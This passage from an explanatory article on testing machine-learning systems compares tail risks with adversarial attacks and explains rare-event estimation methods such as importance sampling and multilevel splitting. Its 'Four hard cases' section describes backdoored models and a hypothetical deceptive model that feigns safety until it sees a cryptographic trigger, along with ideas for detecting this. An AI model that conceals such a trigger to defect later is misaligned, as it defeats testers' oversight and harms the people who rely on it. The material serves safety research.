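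The paper also recommends different research for each problem. For tail risks, it suggests simulating extreme events and building models that adapt as the world changes. It says these models should be more reliable than humans, because even groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. For adversaries, it suggests studying attacks that people can see and attacks the defender hasn't anticipated. It also suggests limiting how many queries an attacker can make, which wouldn't protect a model against natural hazards such as fog.

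This is more a way to divide up research than a proof that the problems are distinct. According to the same paper, it may be possible to unify the two areas, since systems built to withstand adversarial environments might also withstand unusually bad random ones.

Gilmer and colleagues make a stronger case by looking at what attackers do. They searched for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch. A developer defending against such people, unlike one preparing for bad weather, has to know what they want, what they can see of the system and what resources an attack requires.

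Attackers can also change how likely a failure is. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure which happens by chance one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. They conclude that estimates based on past data suit accidents better than attacks. US research funding reflects this distinction. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excludes work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA has funded a separate programme for that work.

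### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can repeat whatever works and switch to something else when it stops working. Suppose a self-driving car always fails when a stop sign is missing or when lane markings are missing, and each happens on one trip in 10,000. Fixing the stop-sign failure roughly halves the failure rate. But the same fix achieves almost nothing against an attacker who can cause either failure, because the attacker will paint over the lane markings instead.

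Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist attack can depend on how likely the defender thinks it is. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and the attackers know the ranking. They avoid the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to succeed. They choose the middle one, so their knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. If they instead attempt whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even a random one.

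Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%, and a successful attack would kill a million people if there were no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000. The attackers choose B unless they can find out beforehand that it will fail, in which case they try A. These assumptions give the following expected deaths:

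| Defence | Attackers can't test B first | Attackers can test B first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attackers can test B, for example, heavy protection against B gives 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000. The defender's estimates of whether each attack would work are the same in both columns, but the best defence changes because of what the attackers can learn.

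Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reach a related conclusion about protecting several sites with a limited budget. The defender should concentrate spending where it has the most effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. This is good evidence for separation because the best solution depends on whether the opponent can choose, though it comes from mathematical models of budgets, not experiments on neural networks.

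Adaptation limits how long a test remains useful. A simulated snowstorm is still a reasonable test of next year's car, provided the developers haven't trained on it, but an old attack may be a poor test of a new defence because the attack's designers tuned it to earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider an evaluation to be of "very limited utility" unless the attacker has adapted to the specific defence.

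Still, adaptation doesn't always distinguish human adversaries from natural events. A social media site may ban someone after one prohibited upload, leaving them little chance to learn. And some accidents do involve a response to the system's behaviour. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as a tail event, automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

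The mathematics can also handle some strategic behaviour. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss under the worst probabilities in some plausible set. Minimizing CVaR has the same form, but a defender facing a strategic opponent needs a different set and must choose it by reasoning about the opponent.

### Four hard cases

Gilmer and colleagues note that wind can blow over a stop sign and a person can knock one over, to show how little an attacker needs to know about machine learning. The car meets the same scene in both cases, and a control system that copes with missing signs would handle both. Treating the two as one problem is therefore nearly right here, except about frequency. Suppose that a fleet crosses a million junctions a day and that wind has removed the sign at one in 100,000 of them. The cars will meet about ten missing signs a day. If someone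 then removes the signs at ten junctions that the fleet crosses 500 times a day each, the cars will meet 5,000 more. The failure probability estimated before the removals would be too low by a factor of about 500, even if the stress test had included missing signs. Treating the problems as nested would fail too if the attack were restricted to faint marks on the sign, because it would miss this scene.

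Intent is harder to judge when millions of people retry the same request without a plan. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request 0.1% of the time. If a million curious users each ask once, about 1,000 will get that answer. If each user tries up to 20 times, and the attempts are independent, each has a chance of 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, of getting it, so about 19,800 users will. Qi and colleagues put people who provoke a model out of curiosity or for amusement in a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial use.

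Separating the two problems by intent gives no clear answer here, but a stress tester can still calculate the risk by using a reference distribution of whole sessions instead of single queries. The view that the problems are identical fits this case best, because the crowd is searching for a failure by random sampling. It fits less well once someone shares a wording that works better, because the next users will start from that wording.

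A crafted string that no ordinary user would type is the clearest case for treating the two problems as separate. Making the medicine assistant perfectly reliable on its ordinary traffic wouldn't prevent the failure this string causes. The problems are nested only in the sense that an attacker who is free to type anything could also type every ordinary question.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others in a passage of their paper. They had suggested that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors occupy a larger volume of the input space. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether an error is easy to find and repeat. For example, the images produced by one standard attack occupy zero volume, yet the attack fools most undefended models with very high probability.

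Goodfellow advised approximating the conditions of actual use, including how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the attack tested. This calculation puts the crafted string back into a reference distribution, but someone has to estimate the share of attackers because it can't be determined from past traffic.

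The last case is a model whose failures depend on a cue that is absent from all test data. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face recognition system that opens a building to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, because someone has trained a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, into it. Random sampling won't reveal the backdoor if nobody in the test photographs wears that item. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adversarial training may not reveal it either, since it trains a classifier to resist small changes to each input.

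The Alignment Research Center considers a harder version, in which the model picks the cue. A system that is only pretending to be safe might wait to misbehave until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. The testers can't solve the puzzle yet, so they can't construct the input. Nesting still holds in principle, because an attacker who could try every input would find the cue, but no real attacker can do that, so the guarantee can't be obtained in practice.

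Both kinds of testing fail here because they need an actual input that causes the failure. Christiano saw more promise in examining the model's internal computation, arguing that a model that fails malignly under some condition must in some sense check for that condition during training, so the check might be visible even on data where the cue never appears. This approach is less promising for benign failures, since a model that fails only because an input is unfamiliar need not have been checking for anything.

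## Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

No practical test will find a backdoor if the testers can't construct its cue. Testers could produce the inputs that cause most rare failures, but they might need an enormous number of tests. A search can reduce that number, whether the goal is to find one failure or to estimate the failure probability. However, the tests that find a failure fastest are usually poor for measuring how often it happens.

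### The cost of random testing

If a system fails with probability p on inputs from the reference distribution, random testing takes an average of 1/p tests to produce one failure. The chance that n tests produce no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 37% after 1/p tests, 14% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p. An evaluator who has seen no failures in 3/p tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p.

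To show that the medicine assistant's severe failures are rarer than one in 100,000, an evaluator would need 300,000 queries without a severe failure, and someone would have to check every answer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a carmaker for which a single accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident before the carmaker could be 95% confident that they were worth deploying.

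Measuring a failure probability p takes more tests than setting an upper limit on it. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, put the number of tests at about 1/(pε²) for a relative error of ε. If p is one in 100,000, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about ten million tests.

Random testing works equally well wherever the failures are, whereas faster methods rely on a guess about where to look and can give wrong results if the guess is bad.

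### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues based their guess on the earlier mistakes of the agent they were testing. They studied two kinds of agent. One steered a simulated car around a randomly generated track and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell over. The tester could choose only the starting condition, which was the track's shape or the body's initial pose. Chance also affected the outcome, so each starting condition x had a failure probability f(x).

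A tester who knew f could find failures quickly, but the finished agents failed too rarely to learn f from them. The median humanoid agent, after training for about 300,000 episodes, fell once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the records from the later part of each agent's training. The network predicted the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Training it required no new episodes because the records already existed.

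The predictor can be useful even if it badly overestimates how often the finished agent fails. If that agent fails a thousandth as often as an earlier version on every track, the most dangerous track is still the same one. But the method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. The records don't include any kind of failure that appears only in the finished agent.

The tester searched for a failure by drawing 1,000 tracks for the driving agent, or 10,000 poses for the humanoid, from the reference distribution. It ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median driving agent failed after an average of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 under random testing. The median humanoid agent failed after an average of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 under random testing. Across five agents of each kind,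 the median speed-up was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Random testing would have taken 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, while the search took 6 minutes after about 70 minutes of training the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions under which the agent had failed during training. In the median case, it took about 10,000 episodes to make a humanoid agent fall. One humanoid agent never fell in its replays, even though it could still fall from other poses.

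Like the adversary in the definition of CVaR, this search could use only inputs that occur under the reference distribution.

### Importance sampling

The same predictor can help estimate the failure probability if the evaluator corrects for having chosen difficult cases. Importance sampling makes this correction by weighting the failures. Let d(x) be the probability of x under the reference distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, from which the evaluator draws the tests. Each failure counts as d(x)/q(x) and each success as 0, and the estimate is the average over all tests. For example, if an input is ten times more likely under the proposal distribution than under the reference distribution, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

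This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true failure probability. A test uses input x with probability q(x) and then fails with probability f(x), so the expected value of one test is:

sum over x of q(x) · f(x) · d(x)/q(x) = sum over x of d(x) · f(x) = p

The proposal cancels out, so a poor choice of q makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur and can cause a failure. If q(x) is zero for such an input, the sum omits it.

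Finding a failure and estimating its probability call for different proposals. A tester who knew f exactly and wanted to find a failure as soon as possible would test the input with the highest f(x), over and over. For the least noisy estimate, Uesato and colleagues prove that the evaluator should instead sample in proportion to:

d(x) · √f(x)

The square root comes from dividing a limited number of tests among the inputs. The part of the estimate's variance that depends on q is the sum of d(x)²f(x)/q(x). As q(x) increases, this sum falls at a rate of d(x)²f(x)/q(x)². The best division makes that rate the same for every input, so q(x) is proportional to d(x)√f(x). A common input should therefore get many tests even if it rarely causes a failure, because those rare failures may make up much of the total.

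Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions from the reference distribution, kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, and ran the agent only on the ones they kept. They measured how many episodes this method needed to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time. It needed 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These improvements, about 15-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold improvements for finding a single failure.

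The estimates were good enough to rank agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. With random testing, 36 of them had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the evaluator had no basis for choosing among them. With the predictor, the evaluator picked a version that was over three times more reliable. The last version in training wasn't necessarily the safest, because reliability rose and fell during training.

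### Two classes of input

A small example shows why finding failures is different from measuring how often they happen. Suppose 99% of inputs belong to class X, on which the system fails 0.01% of the time. The other 1% belong to class Y, on which it fails 1% of the time. The overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0199%, and each class accounts for about half of it.

| Share of tests from X | Average tests to find a failure | Variance of the estimate (random testing = 1) |
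|---|---|---|
| 99% (random testing) | 5,025 | 1 |
| 91% (best for estimating) | 992 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 198 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 111 | 4.9 |
| 0% (best for finding) | 100 | Misses half of the failures |

Testing only Y finds a failure about 50 times sooner than random testing, but gives no information about the failures in X. An evaluator who corrected for the choice of inputs would still estimate a failure rate of 0.01%, half the true rate.

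The best proposal for estimating the failure rate gives X a share of the tests proportional to 0.99 × √0.0001, or 0.0099, and Y a share proportional to 0.01 × √0.01, or 0.001. About 91% of the tests therefore come from X, even though its failure rate is one hundredth of Y's. This proposal reduces the variance by a factor of only about 1.7 compared with random testing. Splitting the tests equally between X and Y produces failures 25 times as often as random testing, but the estimate is no more precise. A high rate of failures during testing is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

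The possible gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. If X never failed, the best proposal would draw every test from Y and reduce the variance by a factor of about 100. The large improvements in the driving and humanoid experiments suggest that those agents' failures were concentrated in relatively few starting conditions.

### The cross-entropy method

An evaluator with a single finished system may have no records of weaker versions. But if a continuous score shows how close each run came to failure, such as the shortest time to collision, the evaluator can use the cross-entropy method to build a proposal distribution in stages:

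1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, and begin with settings close to the reference distribution.
2. Draw test cases from the current distribution, run them and score them.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the worst few runs pass, for example the worst 1%. If this is already stricter than the real definition of failure, use the real definition.
4. Adjust the parameters to fit the runs that passed the threshold. Weight each run by its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the current one.
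5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distribution produces enough real failures.
6. Draw a new set of tests from the final distribution and apply the importance-sampling formula.

The ideal result is the reference distribution restricted to failures. If the outcome depends only on the input, every failure drawn from it has the same weight, p, so a single test would give p exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, so the method looks for the closest match within the chosen family. The weights in step 4 keep the search aimed at the failures most likely to occur naturally. Without them, the search could drift towards severe crashes that would almost never happen. Uesato and colleagues didn't use this method because they recorded only whether an agent failed, which left no score to guide the early stages.

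O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of American highway. Five other cars followed models of human driving learned from recorded traffic. Under the final proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. This proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing.

These gains don't count the runs used to learn the proposal. For a car that steered mainly by laser measurements, 100,000 tests from the proposal gave a standard error of 8.9 per million for the rarest event, compared with 14.1 per million for the same number of random tests. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Random testing with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise, with a standard error of about 5 per million. For a car that steered by camera, the method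 was more precise than random testing even with the learning runs counted. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 tests from the proposal then gave a standard error of 18 per million, whereas 70,000 random tests would have given about 39 per million.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling often works poorly when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. This is why Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multilevel splitting instead. Structural engineers know a version of it as subset simulation. It also needs a continuous score, but it replaces the weights with a product of larger probabilities:

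P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × ... × P(failure, given the last level)

Webb and colleagues began with 10,000 inputs from the reference distribution and scored them by how close the network came to breaking the requirement. They set the first level so that the worst tenth of the inputs reached it, kept only those, and copied them until they had 10,000 again. To separate the duplicates, they moved each input by a long series of small random steps, rejecting any step that fell below the level. They chose the steps by a rule that preserves the relative probabilities, under the reference distribution, of inputs above the level. The worst tenth of the new inputs then set the next level, and so on until the level reached failure. If a tenth of the inputs reach each of five levels, and 40% of the next set are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^5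 × 0.4, or four in a million.

Each level covers a factor of ten, so an event with a probability of one in a trillion takes about 12 levels. With 1,000 random steps per input, this requires roughly 100 million evaluations of the network, whereas random testing would need a trillion on average to see the event once.

If no failure exists, the procedure could run forever, setting levels ever closer to failure without reaching it. The running estimate can only fall, so Webb and colleagues stopped once it fell below a chosen minimum and reported zero. A reported zero therefore means only that the estimate fell below that minimum, which doesn't prove that the network is safe.

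They tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 requirements, and other researchers had used exact methods to show that it could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Random testing with ten billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per requirement, while splitting took about three seconds.

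Webb and colleagues also applied splitting to adversarial examples. They treated every perturbation in the set around an image as equally likely and estimated the share that changed the network's answer. An attack on the same image shows only whether any such perturbation exists. But they warn that splitting may miss adversarial examples whose share is below the chosen minimum, which a real adversary could still find.

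Individual runs can also differ widely. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) describes 100 runs on an event with a probability of 1.27 in ten billion. The estimates averaged 1.18 in ten billion, but their standard deviation was 74% of that average. A rough estimate may still be valuable for an event this rare, but a single run isn't precise enough to report to two decimal places.

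### A commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs before *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs, which puts the crash probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

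They then compared two searches. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent chose the position errors and received a higher reward for likely errors and for crashes. The agent made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes all followed a similar pattern. The other search resembled the cross-entropy method but used a more flexible generator instead of a simple family of distributions. It repeatedly kept the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and trained the generator on those. The truck crashed in only 3.1% of the runs this generator produced, but the crashes were more varied and involved much likelier errors.

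A developer who needs one crash to study would choose adaptive stress testing, which cost about 2 cents in computing per crash instead of 52 cents. The other search is a better starting point for estimating a failure probability. Neither percentage measures how often the truck would crash on a road, because both describe cases that a search had selected. Warner and colleagues also set the random errors at the largest level that a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring them from a real sensor.

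### Estimates that miss a kind of failure

The most serious danger in these methods is that an estimate can be far too low while looking precise. Suppose an evaluator of the two-class system has a predictor that barely detects the failures in X, so that only one test in 1,000 comes from X. In 100,000 tests, the system fails about 1,000 times on Y. About 100 tests come from X, and there is a 99% chance that the system passes all of them. The evaluator would then report a failure probability of 0.01%, half the true value, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate.

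The estimate is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average. In the remaining 1% of cases, a failure on X turns up with a weight of 990, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, fifty times too high. But an evaluator who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error can be much larger. In its example, the input is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the input is too high or too low. Suppose the limits are 4 and −3, but the evaluator knows only about the upper limit and centres the proposal on 4. The estimate will settle at about 32 failures per million, while the true figure is about 1,380. The proposal produces an input below −3 only about once in 800 billion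 tests, so the data would not reveal the mistake.

Repeating the whole procedure doesn't necessarily reveal an error in the estimate either. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) tried an improved cross-entropy method on a problem with three separate regions of failure, one of them easy to overlook. In the hardest case, the average of 50 runs was wrong by 24%, although the standard deviation between runs was only about 7%. Adding components to the proposal distribution so that it could cover more regions made the average less accurate.

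Splitting can go wrong in a similar way if the score leads the samples away from the most probable failures. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives an example in which the samples reach a less probable group of failures instead. The procedure stops as usual because it has found failures, but its estimate of the failure probability is far too low.

The highway experiment may be an example of this. At one threshold, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated 190 dangerous events per million for the camera-steered car (standard error 31), while random testing gave 432 (standard error 90). A gap of this size could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the proposal had neglected some kind of near-collision.

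Uesato and colleagues argued that their estimator must have covered all the failures, since a neglected failure would have a huge weight and make the estimates very noisy. But as the two-class example shows, this noise appears only if a test hits a neglected failure. Better evidence is their comparison of the estimates with the true failure probabilities, which they measured with five million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. An evaluator can't make this comparison when failures are too rare for random testing, which is when the faster methods are most needed.

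Missing a kind of failure doesn't always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that some regions are so improbable that leaving them out hardly changes the estimate. If the lower limit in Arief and colleagues' example were −6 instead of −3, ignoring the failures below it would lower the estimate by only about 0.003%. But to leave out a region safely, the evaluator has to know that it is improbable and that failures there aren't severe enough to matter despite being rare.

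The simplest protection is to draw half of the tests at random. Every input is then at least half as common in testing as it is naturally, so no weight can exceed 2. In the two-class example, about 50,000 of the 100,000 tests would come from X, and the evaluator should see about five failures there. At worst, the variance is about twice that of random testing. The random half doesn't help with neglected failures that are too rare to turn up in it.

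Gao and Karniadakis instead start with a proposal distribution that often samples extreme inputs, then gradually narrow it. In their three-region problem, this reduced the error from 24% to 8% but doubled the spread between runs to 15%, so the more accurate method appeared less precise.

An evaluator can also use error bars that allow for unseen weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) discusses formulas of this kind, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible weight. For the evaluator who drew one test in 1,000 from X, that weight is 990, and the 95% margin of error would be more than 4. A margin that wide is useless for estimating a probability, which can't exceed 1, but it correctly shows how little the evaluator has learned from 100,000 tests.

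Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure rather than its exact value. They train a classifier to mark out a region that is certain to contain every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. A weak classifier marks out too large a region, which makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but the method avoids the hidden underestimate. The guarantee requires that any input more extreme than a failing input also fails. This is plausible for how hard the car in front brakes, but "more extreme" has no obvious meaning for the wording of a question to the medicine assistant.

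## Whether success under attack predicts failure by chance

Attacking a model usually takes much less work than measuring a small failure probability, so developers often know whether attacks succeed but not how often the model fails by chance. Predicting the second from the first would save them a great deal of work. The definition of adversarial risk doesn't guarantee that this is possible, because it ignores how likely each permitted change is. For image classifiers, geometry sometimes links the two. For language models, the evidence comes mainly from comparing test results with what happened after release.

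### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for a link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They studied Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose that near a given photograph, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Then only one part of the noise matters, the part that pushes the photograph straight towards the boundary. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The classifier fails when the push exceeds d, the distance to the boundary, so the error rate μ equals Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives:

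d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at a noise scale of 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so typical noise of this scale has a length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. This noise causes no error 99% of the time because almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary, where it has no effect. A change of only 0.23 directly towards the boundary is enough to cause an error.

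The same formula gives the distance for lower error rates:

| Error rate in noise of scale 0.1 | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 82 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 65 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion would increase the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60, so the classifier would still be easy to attack.

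The table also shows why inferring a rare failure probability from an attack is risky. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.60 but misses one at 0.50, the formula gives an error rate of one in a billion, but the true rate is about 290 times higher.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula described them. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line, for both CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks. In one example, noise of scale 0.08 made a network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25, and the attack found one at 0.19. But the noise rate for that label didn't indicate how close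 errors with other labels were. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda as an indri (a kind of lemur).

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If noise of scale σ causes an error with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For example, if a classifier has a 1% error rate under noise of scale 0.1, at least half of its noisy images lie within about 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the original, clean image to the nearest error.

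Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers on adversarial examples and on random corruptions seem to be "attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". They also found that several published ImageNet defences did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks rely on, and their designers could have detected the problem with a simple noise test.

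### Where the link fails

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits is an exception. It resists attacks that make small pixel changes, but it was less accurate than an ordinary network under two kinds of random noise. The resistance apparently comes from a threshold it learned to apply to each pixel, which cancels out small changes. In Gaussian noise of scale 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which overwrites randomly chosen pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

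The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network also departed from the formula. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its error rate in noise, although it handled Gaussian noise better than an ordinary network.

Images also vary in ways other than Gaussian noise. The same CIFAR10 network was 55% accurate on images with severely reduced contrast, while an ordinary network was 86% accurate. Even a change that people can barely see may reduce accuracy. An ImageNet network was 57% accurate on very noisy images but only 10% accurate on the same images after JPEG compression.

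In a more recent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared CIFAR10 networks trained by different methods. Three of the networks had 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, but they differed in the heaviest uniform noise. On images it had initially classified correctly, the ordinarily trained network stayed correct 47% of the time, compared with 70% for the one trained on random noise and 68% for the one trained on CVaR. Accuracy under attack could not have predicted this difference.

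Seven other networks had been trained with attacks. They were 44% to 49% accurate under the strongest attack and stayed correct 93% to 95% of the time in the heaviest noise. A developer who knew that a network belonged to this group could have predicted that it would cope well with noise. But within the group, the network with the lowest accuracy under attack did best in noise, though the differences were small.

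### Noise of the same size as the attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, questions whether a successful attack helps predict failure under random noise of the same size. For each image that a network classified correctly, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations and counted the image as a failure if any of them changed the classification. If none of 700,000 draws does so, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a random perturbation changing that image's classification is below about four in a million. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, attacks changed the classification of far more images than this random search did, except when the permitted perturbations were large.

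The flat-boundary formula predicts this result, although it may seem to contradict the earlier one. Ford and colleagues compared a short attack with much longer noise, whereas Rossolini made them equally long. Suppose the nearest error is again at distance 0.23, but the noise has a total length of 1. Spread over 150,528 values, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0026 per value. The error is then about 90 standard deviations away, and the chance that the noise reaches it is less than one in 10^1,700.

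The same successful attack is therefore consistent with a 1% error rate in heavy noise and with practically no errors in faint noise. To predict failures by chance, a developer has to know how much noise to expect in use, and can't learn this from the attack.

### From random noise to the attack direction

An attack might succeed because it has found a broad region of errors or because it has found one unusual point. To tell these apart, Rossolini tested perturbations that lean towards the attack without copying it. Let v be the direction of the attack, scaled to length 1, and let z be random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each pixel value. Each test perturbation points in the direction:

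κv + z

Rossolini rescaled each random perturbation to the same size as the attack. The concentration parameter κ sets how closely the perturbation follows the attack's direction. At κ = 0 the perturbation is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. The directional noisy risk is the share of these perturbations that cause an error. If this risk is high even at a small κ, the attack lies in a broad region of errors.

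Rossolini used the fourth root of the number of pixel values, which is about 20 for ImageNet, as a reference point. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 when no pixel could change by more than 8/255.

| Attack | Success rate | Directional noisy risk at κ ≈ 20 | κ at which the risk reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossolini's directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
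| Gradient steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| Gradient steps with added noise (PGN) | 100% | 8.0% | 52 |
| Projected gradient descent, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |

Five of the six attacks succeeded on almost every image, yet their noisy risks differed by a factor of nearly six. Rossolini designed the first attack to have a high noisy risk. At each step, it averages the gradient over ten random perturbations that lean towards the current attack direction, which favours broad regions of errors. Researchers usually consider the one-step attack weak, and it failed on about 9% of the images, so it is more surprising that its noisy risk was more than four times that of 20-step projected gradient descent.

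A weak attack can also be better for comparing networks. Projected gradient descent with 20 steps succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all four networks in the study, so it couldn't rank them. The one-step attack did separate them, and its success rates put them in the same order as the noisy risk of Rossolini's attack:

| Network | Success rate of the one-step attack | Noisy risk of Rossolini's attack |
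|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 18% |
| WideResNet-101 | 84% | 13% |
| ViT-B | 70% | 8% |

Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but an attack that always succeeds clearly can't distinguish between them.

Directional noisy risk is not a failure probability, though. At κ = 20, the average perturbation is about 87 degrees from the attack, close to the 90-degree average for random noise, but random noise would never produce a shift this large towards the attack in practice. Its component along the attack has a standard deviation of 1 before rescaling, so a shift of 20 is 20 standard deviations. The 17.8% in the table is useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't mean that ResNet-50 fails on 17.8% of noisy images.

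Rossolini presents κ ≈ 20 as a convenient reference point rather than an optimal choice. One argument for it is that ranking images by their noisy risk at this level still gives an order fairly similar to the order under purely random noise.

The network's confidence may be a better guide to which images are at risk. At κ = 5, the network had low confidence on most of the images with high noisy risk before any perturbation. Confident answers became vulnerable in large numbers only at κ = 50 or more. Confidence is unreliable against a determined attacker, but it might help a developer find the inputs most likely to fail by accident.

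### Replaying real conversations

Text has no obvious equivalent of a noise scale or a flat boundary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators may therefore learn little from one prompt about even the most similar prompts, so they need to know which prompts people actually send.

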